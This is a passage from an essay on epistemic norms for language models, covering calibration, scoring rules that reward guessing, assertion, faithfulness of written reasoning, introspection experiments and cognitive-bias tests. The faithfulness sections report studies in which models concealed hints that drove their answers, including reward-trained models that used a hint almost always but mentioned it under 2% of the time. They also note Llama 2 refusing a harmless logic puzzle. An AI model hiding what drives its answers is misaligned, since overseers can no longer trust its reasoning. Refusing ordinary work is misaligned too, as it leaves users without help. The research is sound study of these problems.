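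More recent tests have asked models to state their confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* had models estimate their chances of completing tasks. All of them were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. They resemble Forecaster C more than Forecaster B. Several models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, even though they were gaining evidence of how the work was going.

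The most capable models state probabilities that fit their other answers well. This doesn't guarantee calibration, because a model could be consistent and still overconfident in every answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers argue that models keep guessing like this partly because most tests reward it.

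A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Suppose two pupils take a test of 100 questions with four options each, and both know 60 of the answers. One leaves the other 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and scores about 70. A company that chose between two models by such scores would pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests for language models and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit.

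Their remedy is to penalize errors. The instructions would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering would then be

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, but this doesn't fit its formula.) The average score is then 4*p* − 3, so it pays to answer only with more than 75% confidence. The pupil who guessed now scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the one who left blanks still has 60.

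This argument applies to any test-taker who wants a high score, and examiners have long used it with people. Older versions of the American SAT and some Indian entrance exams have deducted points for wrong answers. A penalty gives test-takers a reason to use an estimate of their chances of being right, but it doesn't give them the estimate. A model that was 90% sure of everything would answer every question whether the threshold was 0.5 or 0.75.

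According to Kalai and colleagues, people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, whereas models are always taking a test. This exaggerates the contrast, because developers also train models on ratings of ordinary conversations. But those ratings may not teach models to admit uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models learn to sound confident and fluent because these qualities tend to earn reward, and that using another language model to grade responses makes the problem worse.

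Rewards for guessing can't fully explain why models state falsehoods, because base models do so before anyone grades their answers. Many texts mention Einstein's birthday, but a less famous person's may appear only in a single obituary, and a model can't work out such a date from any pattern. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is used to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

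A base model can be calibrated in its token probabilities and still mislead its readers. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may sensibly give each date a probability of 1/365. The program that generates the text then draws one of these dates and prints it without any sign of doubt. Post-training can prevent these errors by teaching the model to write "I don't know" in such cases.

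### Whether an answer is an assertion

A pupil who guesses in an exam isn't deceiving anyone, because everyone understands that exam answers may be guesses. But if the pupil tells a stranger that the last train leaves at eleven, and is only guessing, they have done something wrong even if the guess is right, because the stranger took the statement as an assertion.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the philosopher Timothy Williamson argued that people should assert only what they know. Suppose your friend has one of a million tickets in a lottery that has been drawn, but neither of you has heard the result. It seems wrong to tell her flatly that her ticket has lost, though you may say that it has almost certainly lost. Williamson's explanation is that you know the odds but not the result.

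Jennifer Lackey defended a weaker norm in *Norms of Assertion* (2007), on which it must be reasonable for speakers to believe what they assert, and they must assert it at least partly for that reason. She imagines a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but recognizes that the scientific evidence supports it, so she teaches her pupils that humans evolved. The teacher doesn't believe what she says, so she doesn't know it, but her assertion seems proper.

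If language models have no beliefs, they have no knowledge either, and under Williamson's norm they should never assert anything. Lackey's norm comes closer to what users need because it concerns the grounds for a statement. It still refers to what a speaker could reasonably believe, but one could adapt it for speakers that may lack beliefs by requiring them to state as fact only what the available evidence supports.

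A model's output may not be an assertion. On one common account, asserting something means taking responsibility for its truth. Sarma argues that models can't be responsible for anything. If so, the company that offers the model might be making the assertion instead. Similarly, when a recorded voice at a station announces that the 10:15 is on time, it is arguably the railway that makes the assertion, not the loudspeaker.

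The norm that guesses should be presented as guesses protects people who rely on a statement. Someone who hears a wrong train announcement misses the train whether a person or a machine made it, so we can apply the norm to a model's outputs before deciding who, if anyone, is asserting them.

### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. This norm is weaker than Williamson's, since people can believe things they don't know. It doesn't cover what Anthropic calls performative assertions, which both sides understand are not expressions of the speaker's own view, such as lines in a role that the user requested.

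Anthropic also asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. A speaker can meet either requirement without meeting the other. A doctor who feels 95% sure and says so, but is right 70% of the time, is sincere but badly calibrated. If she felt 70% sure and said 95%, her confidence would be calibrated but her report of it would be false.

OpenAI (2025) publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. The October 2025 version ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking puts "I don't know" above a wrong answer, unlike the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

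But the ranking alone doesn't make hedging worthwhile. Suppose a confident answer scores 2 points if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 1 or −1, and no answer scores 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, a confident answer scores 4*p* − 2 on average and a hedged one scores 2*p* − 1. The confident answer is better when *p* is above 0.5, and not answering is better when *p* is below 0.5, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer loses 4 points instead, a confident answer averages 6*p* − 4. The best choice is then no answer below 50%, a hedged answer between 50% and 75%, and a confident answer above 75%. A developer who trained a model on this ranking would therefore have to penalize confident errors much more than hedged ones to make hedging worthwhile.

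OpenAI also treats unnecessary hedging as a fault. One example uses MD5 hashes, 32-character codes that a standard program calculates from text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model should just give it, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor flaw. The model hasn't memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should recommend a tool for calculating it. If the model makes up a hash, it breaks the rule even if it says "I believe", but leaving those words out is worse.

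OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty with everyday phrases such as "I think", and to give percentages only when someone asks for them. Most people talk this way, but a listener can't tell whether "I think" means 55% or 90%. A phrase that covers such a wide range is also hard to check for calibration.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a model may pretend not to know something. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants to hide that a chatbot runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI accepts "I'm not sure" as an answer when a user asks. Anthropic allows Claude to avoid confirming or denying which model a product uses, but not to deny being Claude. A speaker who is sure but says "I'm not sure" misreports their confidence, which declining to answer would not do.

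Both documents describe goals that the models don't always meet. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to its document, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should respond to questions with false premises.

### The reasons people give

Someone who asks "Why do you think the bridge is unsafe?" may want evidence about the bridge or the causes of your opinion. An engineer who points to a crack has given evidence. But if she had already condemned the bridge because she dislikes its designer, the crack doesn't explain her opinion. A faithful explanation states a reason that helped cause the answer.

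People often misreport their reasons, even when they are trying to be honest. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers preferred the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone said no when asked whether it might have affected them.

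Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, apparently by accident, and many of them solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third said the swinging cord had helped.

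According to Nisbett and Wilson, people usually can't observe what causes their judgments. They explain them using common theories about what makes someone prefer a pair of stockings or solve a puzzle. In some experiments, outside observers who had only a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants, so the participants seemed to have no special knowledge of their own minds. People's explanations are still often right because the theories are often right. For example, someone who says they braked because the light was red is probably correct.

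On a more charitable reading, the last pair seemed better because of its position, and the shoppers truthfully reported this impression. Their explanation would then be faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the effect of position.

### Whether models mention a hint

Researchers test models in a similar way by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option A, or the answer itself in data attached to the question. They looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, since the hint had very probably caused those answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases on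 average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

Chen and colleagues also trained models in artificial settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to use the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Training had rewarded them for giving the answer but not for mentioning the hint.

These models date from early 2025, and results vary between models and kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. That study tested only hints that came from a user's suggestion.

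The percentages look similar to Maier's, but his participants could not go back and watch him touch the cord again, while a hint stays in the model's context as it writes. The model therefore has access to the hint, but it may have no way of telling that the hint affected its answer.

Failing to mention a hint is also different from giving a false reason. If a model works through a chemistry problem, can't decide between two options and then picks the one the professor suggested, its work on the chemistry is still one cause of its answer. An explanation that cites only the chemistry is faithful but leaves out the professor's influence, which the user would want to know about. Claude's claim that it had carried the 1 in its addition was worse, because the method it described apparently played no part in the answer.

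Testing whether a model's stated reasons actually produced its answer requires changing the reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes 2023 experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the part they changed. In many cases, models still reached the correct answer. But this result is ambiguous when the change is a mistake, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

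Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on pairs of questions that can't both have the same answer. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a different argument each time. The model probably chose at least one of those answers before producing the argument for it. Reasoning models were more faithful than others overall, but not entirely faithful.

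### Whether models have any access to themselves

If models explain themselves only by applying theories learned from human text, an outsider with the same theories could explain them equally well. A model that could introspect would have an advantage. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for this advantage by training one model to predict its own responses and a second model on examples of the first one's responses. The first model predicted itself better than the second did on simple questions, such as whether a response would favour a short-term or a long-term option, but the researchers could not get the same result on more complex tasks.

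*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used a more direct method. The researchers identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity while it was answering. They had told the model they might do this, and asked whether it noticed anything. Even with the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time.

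The model reported an injected thought immediately, before it had written anything that gave the concept away, so the report must have depended on the internal activity itself. If the model had first written several sentences about shouting, it could have guessed the concept by reading its own text, as anyone else could.

Control trials are also necessary, because a model might say yes whenever someone asks about injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model in the prompt that half of the trials will contain no injection. A model that always said yes would then be wrong half the time. The researchers separately check whether the model names the right concept, since it could notice an injection but misidentify the concept.

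Even a correct report may contain invented details. Claude Opus 4.1 described the injected thought about capital letters as "overly intense", and the researchers warn that this may not reflect anything in the model's internal state. In another experiment, they put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said that the word was an accident. When they also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended and give a reason for it. The model seems to have consulted its earlier internal state, but it made up the reason.

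These experiments give some evidence that models can detect certain states in themselves, but they don't show that a model can tell why it gave an answer. People can also detect some of their own states, such as pain, without knowing how they do things like keep their balance.

### What to say without self-access

Neither people nor language models should claim insight into their own reasoning that they lack. If they present a guess about the causes of a judgment as an observation, they are asserting something without good grounds. OpenAI applies a similar rule to consciousness. Its models should not confidently claim or deny being conscious, because nobody has settled whether AI can be.

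"Explain how you reached your answer" is good advice for someone who can remember the steps of a calculation on paper, but a thinker that can't observe its own method will make up an explanation if it tries to follow this advice. How well a model can follow it therefore depends on the model and the question. A model could accurately report that it searched the web for a date, since the search is in its context, but it may have no way of knowing how it added two numbers in a single step.

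Stating confidence accurately requires less insight into one's own reasoning than explaining an answer does. A forecaster who had no idea how she reached her predictions could still become calibrated by tracking how often they came true, and training could similarly teach a model to say "probably" about the kinds of answers it usually gets right.

A speaker who can't observe what caused their belief can still give useful reasons for it. An engineer who doesn't know what first made her doubt a bridge can point to a crack in it, and others can check whether the crack makes the bridge unsafe. A model can also offer evidence or a calculation that supports its answer, as long as it doesn't present this as an account of how it reached the answer.

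A model can also mention things that might have influenced its answer. Medical journals ask researchers to declare payments from drug companies, even if the researchers don't know whether the money affected their conclusions. Similarly, a model could point out that the question included a professor's opinion, since it only has to read the context to know that.

Anthropic goes further and wants the reasoning Claude shows to reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour. This is a reasonable standard, but a model without enough access to its own reasoning can't meet it just by trying to be honest. Its developers would have to train it so that its answers depend on what it writes, and then test this by changing the hints and the written steps.

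## Whether human cognitive biases are also errors in language models

When the listed price of a house goes up, buyers are willing to pay more for it. Psychologists often cite this as a case of anchoring, a cognitive bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate towards it. But sellers usually know something about their houses, so a higher price is some evidence that a house is worth more. The buyers have made a mistake only if they give the price more weight than it deserves. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a norm, so showing that a judgment is biased requires showing that the norm is genuine and applies to whoever made the judgment.

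Researchers have given language models many of the tests that psychologists use to reveal biases in people, and the models often give the same answers as people. Some of those answers may not be errors even in people, and others may be errors in people for reasons that don't apply to models.

### Judging a model as if it were a person

Thorstad's *Cognitive bias in large language models* examines several of these tests. Because many philosophers doubt that norms apply to models at all, he uses a surrogate account, which counts a model as biased if a human who gave the same answer under similar conditions would be biased. In one experiment, people saw a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous male actors, and later remembered it as having more women than men. Psychologists call this availability bias, because the famous names came to mind more easily. On this account, a model that made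 the same mistake would have the same bias.

It is not obvious what counts as similar conditions. The people in the experiment answered from memory, but a model usually has the whole list in its context. A wrong answer is a worse mistake when the list is still available, because a person who could see it could count the names, and we would blame the error on carelessness rather than on how memory works.

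The surrogate account also assumes that people and models share norms. Thorstad accepts that if their norms were radically different, judging models by human standards would be "an illicit change of normative standards". He replies that anyone who believes their norms are that different has little reason to look for human biases in models. That is a fair answer to the researchers who do look for them, but it doesn't show that the norms are shared. The assumption is safest where the standard is truth or the weight of evidence, because those standards don't depend on human memory or other human limits.

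### The four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason devised one of the best-known tests of reasoning in the 1960s. In Thorstad's version, four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test whether every card with an ace on one side has a two on the other.

Only a card with an A on one side and no 2 on the other breaks the rule. The correct choice is therefore to turn over the A, which might not have a 2 on its back, and the 7, which might have an A. The K is irrelevant. So is the 2, because the rule allows other letters to have a 2 on the back. Fewer than 10% of people choose exactly the A and the 7, and a typical answer is the A and the 2.

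In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that the typical answer is sensible. Suppose you suspect that eating truffles causes a purple rash. Asking someone with a purple rash whether they have eaten truffles would be useful. Asking someone without a rash would be much less useful, because hardly anyone eats truffles and the answer will almost certainly be no, whether or not you are right.

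Oaksford and Chater assume that people are comparing two hypotheses about the cards. Either every ace has a two on its back, or aces and twos are unrelated, so that an ace is no more likely than any other card to have a two. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy,

−Σ P(hypothesis) × log₂ P(hypothesis)

which is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The best card to turn is the one that can be expected to reduce this number most. Here are the expected reductions, in bits, for two imaginary packs, starting from equal credence in both hypotheses.

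| Card | Aces on 10% of cards, twos on 20% | Aces on 50% of cards, twos on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| K | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

In the first pack, half of the twos have an ace on the back if the rule holds, but only a tenth do if aces and twos are unrelated. Finding an ace behind the 2 would therefore raise your credence in the rule from 0.5 to 0.83. An ace behind the 7 would refute the rule, but you should expect to find one only 5% of the time, and not finding one raises your credence to just 0.53. The typical choice of A and 2 is therefore the most informative pair in this pack. In the second pack, where both properties are common, the most informative pair is A and 7, which is also the logically correct choice.

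So the defence works only if both properties are rare. Oaksford and Chater assume, with some justification, that people treat them as rare by default, because any property usually has many alternatives (most cards, for example, aren't aces).

The defence also depends on what the question means. Wason originally asked people which cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the experimenter was lying. Turning over the 2 can never expose a lie, however rare aces are. Choosing it makes sense only for someone who treats the four cards as a sample for learning about a general pattern. People may well read the task that way, since everyday rules rarely concern just four objects.

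### Whether this defence works for a model

Thorstad applies the defence to results in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022). Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, chose the logical pair at most about half the time in any version of the task, and often turned over the card corresponding to the 2. Thorstad argues that anyone who accepts Oaksford and Chater's defence of people should accept it for models too. He thinks the case for models may be even stronger, because critics doubt that people can do such complex probability calculations, whereas models are probabilistic systems with a lot of computing power.

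However, a network that assigns probabilities to words doesn't necessarily work out how informative a card is. The defence also rests on experience of a world in which most properties are rare, and a text-only model has no such experience of its own. It could still learn the assumption from what people write, because most properties are also rare among the things they describe. But writers prefer unusual events, and newspapers report plane crashes while ignoring safe landings, so a model might overestimate how common a particular event is even if its general assumption is sound.

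A model might also choose A and 2 just because an ace and a two are mentioned in the rule. Psychologists call this matching bias, and they test for it by adding "not" to the rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with an odd number does *not* have an uppercase letter on the other side. A card showing D could then break the rule, so the logical choice includes it. People still tend to pick the odd number and the D, as they did without the "not", which suggests that they pick whatever is mentioned in the rule.

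Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in several models. When the rules were arbitrary, Gemma 3 27B wrongly chose the card that fitted the second half of the rule in 70% of cases if the rule named what was on the card, and in 2.5% if it used "not". Oaksford and Chater's account can explain some matching, because "not a two" describes most cards and so isn't rare. But it doesn't work well for rules about uppercase and lowercase letters, since neither kind is rare, so Gemma's choices look more like a response to words than a search for information.

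A more direct test would be to tell a model how common each property is. If the model chose the 2 when aces and twos were rare and the 7 when they were common, that would support Oaksford and Chater's explanation.

Newer models often give the logical answer anyway. The four reasoning models that Abe and colleagues tested chose exactly the right cards for 40% to 70% of the arbitrary rules, without seeing any worked examples. They did better on rules about obligations, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and three got at least 97% of these right. People also find such rules much easier.

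The probabilistic defence doesn't apply to mistakes about the nurses, because someone enforcing the rule is looking for violations, and a nurse who is wearing gloves can't be violating it. The small model Gemma 3 4B got only 17.5% of the obligation rules right, and its wrong answers count as errors on either reading of the task.

The purpose of the question also matters for belief bias, the tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Lampinen and colleagues give this example: all students read, and some people who read also write essays, therefore some students write essays. The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People are much less likely to accept the same argument when it concludes that some students are professors. Models were also swayed by how believable a conclusion was. Thorstad points out that a conclusion's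 prior probability properly affects how probable it is after the argument. That is a good defence if a user wants to know whether students write essays, but not if the user asks whether the argument is valid, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

Thorstad also argues that when two thinkers as different as people and models give the same strange answer, they are more likely to be responding sensibly to the problem than making the same mistake by coincidence. This would be a strong argument if models had developed independently of people. But models learn from human writing, and human raters help to train them, so a shared answer may be a shared mistake. Itzhak and colleagues found in 2024 that post-training can also introduce biases or strengthen existing ones.

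### Using what one has seen

In the other two cases that Thorstad examines, researchers may have mistaken a model's use of evidence for a bias. Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 to classify descriptions of pairs of drugs into five categories, four for different kinds of text about an interaction and one for no interaction. They then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and argued that an unbiased model would choose each category 20% of the time. The model chose "no interaction" more often than that, which they called availability bias.

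But 85.2% of the cases in the data were in that category. A doctor who has learned that most pairs of drugs don't interact should expect the same of a pair she knows nothing about. The 20% standard also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If the researchers had merged the four kinds of interaction into one, an unbiased model would have had to choose "no interaction" half the time.

Thorstad adds that the model relied on its experience too little, if anything. With the full training set, it chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time. But with only 100 training examples, it did so about 98% of the time, which is higher than the share in the data. Even that isn't clearly a fault, because someone who always gives the most probable answer will say "no interaction" every time, while someone reporting a probability should say something like 85%. We can't tell whether the model over-used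 its evidence without knowing which of these it was supposed to do.

Jones and Steinhardt tested for anchoring in two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen, by placing a misleading function before each programming problem. The function began with up to eight lines of the correct solution and ended with wrong ones, such as an instruction to print a value instead of returning it. With this function in the prompt, the models solved fewer problems and often copied the wrong lines.

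In the classic demonstration of anchoring, people spun a wheel and then estimated how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were closer to the irrelevant number on the wheel than they should have been. The code, by contrast, was relevant to the problem and partly right. Thorstad argues that the models also had good reason to trust it, since programmers rarely plant misleading code. To show anchoring bias, the researchers would have to show that the models gave the code too much weight.

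His argument justifies paying attention to the misleading code more than it justifies copying it. Each problem also came with a specification of what the program should do and examples of correct results. A programmer who finds a half-finished function will reasonably start from it, but she should notice if it contradicts the specification. The norm of weighing all one's evidence also applies to a model that has the specification in its context.

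An obviously random number, such as one from the spin of a wheel, would make a cleaner test because a model would have no reason to give it any weight.

### Two descriptions of the same outcome

Framing effects are harder to defend. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under Program A, while under Program B there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programs were the same, but most of the first group chose the certain outcome and most of the second group chose the gamble. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller,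 2023) reported the same pattern in language models.

In a 2024 summary of an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad accepted that these framing effects in models were real and undesirable. The later version instead lists framing among the alleged biases that still need assessment.

One possible defence is that the descriptions don't mean quite the same thing in conversation. "200 people will be saved" can suggest that at least 200 will be, and a model trained on human conversation could learn to read it that way. A tester can rule out that reading by stating both halves of each outcome, such as that exactly 200 people live and exactly 400 die. If the model's choice still depended on which half came first, the defence would fail.

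Even then, the fault would be in a choice and not necessarily in a belief, because a person could know that the two descriptions are equivalent and still feel differently about them. A framing effect clearly breaks an epistemic norm when it leads to a false belief. For example, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and an equally qualified one with an 83% success rate. Anyone who thinks the second surgeon is safer is wrong, because the first has a success rate of 89%.

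### What surveys of bias measure

In one of the largest surveys of bias in models, Knipper and colleagues wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, created many variants of each, and collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. On average, each model gave the biased answer between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. Larger models were generally less biased. More detailed prompts reduced most biases by up to 14.9%, but increased overattribution, or blaming someone's character for behaviour that their circumstances might explain, by up to 8.8%.

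These percentages are error rates only if the researchers classified the answers correctly, which is doubtful for some of their own examples. In one, you meet an electrician and a therapist. One is wearing overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues say it is biased to answer that the smartly dressed one is the therapist, because they consider both equally likely to be.

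But clothes are evidence of occupation. Suppose that 30% of electricians and 2% of therapists wear overalls, and that the rest dress smartly. The odds that the smartly dressed person is the therapist are then

(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.02) = 21

or 21 to 1. A model that refused to guess would be ignoring good evidence. There may be moral reasons not to judge people by their clothes, but they don't make the two possibilities equally likely.

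Another illustration offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so Knipper and colleagues count the safe choice as biased. But someone who chooses it may dislike risk without having any false belief about the odds. The two illustrations come from the categories of representativeness and prospect theory, which Knipper and colleagues single out for especially high rates of bias. If the test scenarios resemble the illustrations, some of what they count as bias is reasonable use of evidence or ordinary caution.

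Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, separate preferences from beliefs, which makes their results easier to interpret. One of their questions about preferences comes from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first version, you have received $1,000 and can take another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Counting the initial money, both versions offer a choice between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second, contrary to the standard economic theory of rational choice.

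The larger, more advanced models of 2023 and 2024 answered such questions more like people, but answered questions about beliefs more rationally.

| Model | Human-like answers to 6 preference questions | Model | Correct answers to 10 belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 |

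Bini and colleagues found the same contrast in financial tasks. When forecasting a series of numbers, smaller models overestimated how long each change would last, as people do, while larger models were close to the truth. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power improve their beliefs. Instructing a model to think like a rational investor made its answers about both preferences and beliefs modestly more rational.

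The study is a working paper with few questions, many of them famous enough to appear in training data. Still, one would expect this contrast if developers reward both human-like choices and true answers. The human-like choices may not be faults, because the theory of rational choice is about how people should pursue their own goals, and a model has no money to win or lose. A model advising a cautious investor should respect her caution. But a false belief about how a price will change is a fault in both people and models.

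### Mistakes that people don't usually make

Earlier models often made mistakes that differed from the typical human ones. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) tested seven models on twelve classic tasks, including the Wason task, and ran each task ten times. GPT-3.5 made the typical human mistake in 21.7% of runs and some other mistake in 44.1%. GPT-4 reached the right answer by sound reasoning in 69.2% of runs, and most of its mistakes were also unlike people's. Llama 2 70B gave no answer in 41.7% of runs. It refused to discuss a puzzle about a bank clerk named Linda, on the grounds that the question contained harmful stereotypes.

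In one version of the Wason task, letters to the USA needed a 90-cent stamp. Google's Bard correctly explained that it had to turn over two of the four letters, one with a 50-cent stamp and one addressed to the USA. It then answered with only the letter addressed to the USA. This breaks a norm that applies to any thinker that offers reasons: its conclusion should fit the reasons it gives.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also consider it irrational that the same model gave different answers in different runs. Psychologists ask each person only once, so the comparison with people is uneven. If each run is a separate believer, ten runs are more like ten people, and people disagree about these puzzles too. The variation is still bad for users, who may get the wrong answer from a model that usually gives the right one.

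Human-like mistakes may be a stage that models pass through. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues that gave trick questions to OpenAI's models. The smaller models mostly gave odd answers, larger ones gave the tempting wrong answers that people give, and GPT-4 mostly gave correct answers. On that evidence, a model that starts to show a human bias may be getting better at the task.

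A model can differ from people without making an error. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Rathkopf (2026) warns against dismissing a model's strategy as incompetent because no human would use it, and warns that incidental features of a task can hide a model's abilities.

Multiple-choice questions seem to cause failures of this kind. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes asking Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, what type of energy a radiator gives off. When the options were (A) heat, (B) light, (C) solar and (D) electrical, it correctly chose A. When the researchers reordered the options so that A was electrical, solar or light, it still chose A every time.

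The order of the options is not evidence about radiators, so letting it decide the answer breaks the same norm as letting a wish decide. Choosing A could be defended, as Thorstad defends the drug classifier, if most of the right answers in the training data were labelled A and the model had no other information about the answer. But Phi-3-mini did have other information, since it gave heat a probability of 0.32 to 0.44 even when heat was not option A. A preference for A should override that only if A were right much more often than the other letters, and test-writers usually take care to avoid this.

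Position also affects people's choices, as it did when shoppers preferred the stockings on the far right. But those stockings were identical, so no pair was a worse choice than another. A person who knows that radiators give off heat won't answer "solar" because it comes first. On the surrogate account, the model's answer is therefore a bias, though a researcher who tested only for familiar human biases might never find it.

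Position bias is smaller in the best models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a Claude model chose among five responses to international crises, in a new random order each time. It chose the first option 22.1% of the time and the second 18.8%, whereas without position bias each would be close to 20%. With almost 30,000 answers, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) also reports that position bias in questions about videos narrows in frontier models but does not disappear. That study always labelled the options in alphabetical order, so its results can't show whether models respond to the position or to the letter. Relabelling the options would help only if the letter causes the bias.

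A small average effect can also hide many individual changes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested how often a model declined to answer questions about social groups. Changing the order of the options altered the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and refusing on 7.8% of the questions. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, but the order of the options could still affect whether a user who asked a single question got an answer.

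## Working step by step, considering the opposite and seeking second opinions

A pupil checking her homework might write out her working, ask how her answer could be wrong, and compare it with a friend's. These habits help partly because people can keep only a little in mind at once, get attached to their first ideas, and make different mistakes from their friends. A user can ask a language model to do the same things, but these reasons may not apply to the model, so recommending the habits for models needs another justification, or at least a test.

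### Why written steps help a model

Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 in their head has to remember 1,410 while working out 282, unless they write the first number down. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compares a model's chain of thought to a notebook that spares a person's short-term memory. But a model can already access everything in its context, including the question. Its limitation is that the network has a fixed number of layers and does the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

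Suppose a network has 40 layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but for each token only 40 can happen one after another. A result from the last layer can't go back to the first while the model is computing the same token. Once the model writes the result down, it becomes part of the input, and all 40 layers can build on it.

Some problems need many operations in sequence. For example, someone might hide a ball under one of five cups and then swap pairs of cups 1,000 times. The obvious way to find the ball is to track it one swap at a time. Computer scientists doubt that any method could find it in a fixed number of rounds of parallel operations, regardless of the number of swaps. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to solve 1,000 easy problems, one after another.

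*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that without a chain of thought, a transformer's depth limits how many computations it can do in sequence, and that writing out *T* steps raises the limit to *T*. In experiments on three tasks thought to require many sequential steps, transformers that didn't write out steps needed a huge number of layers or failed altogether.

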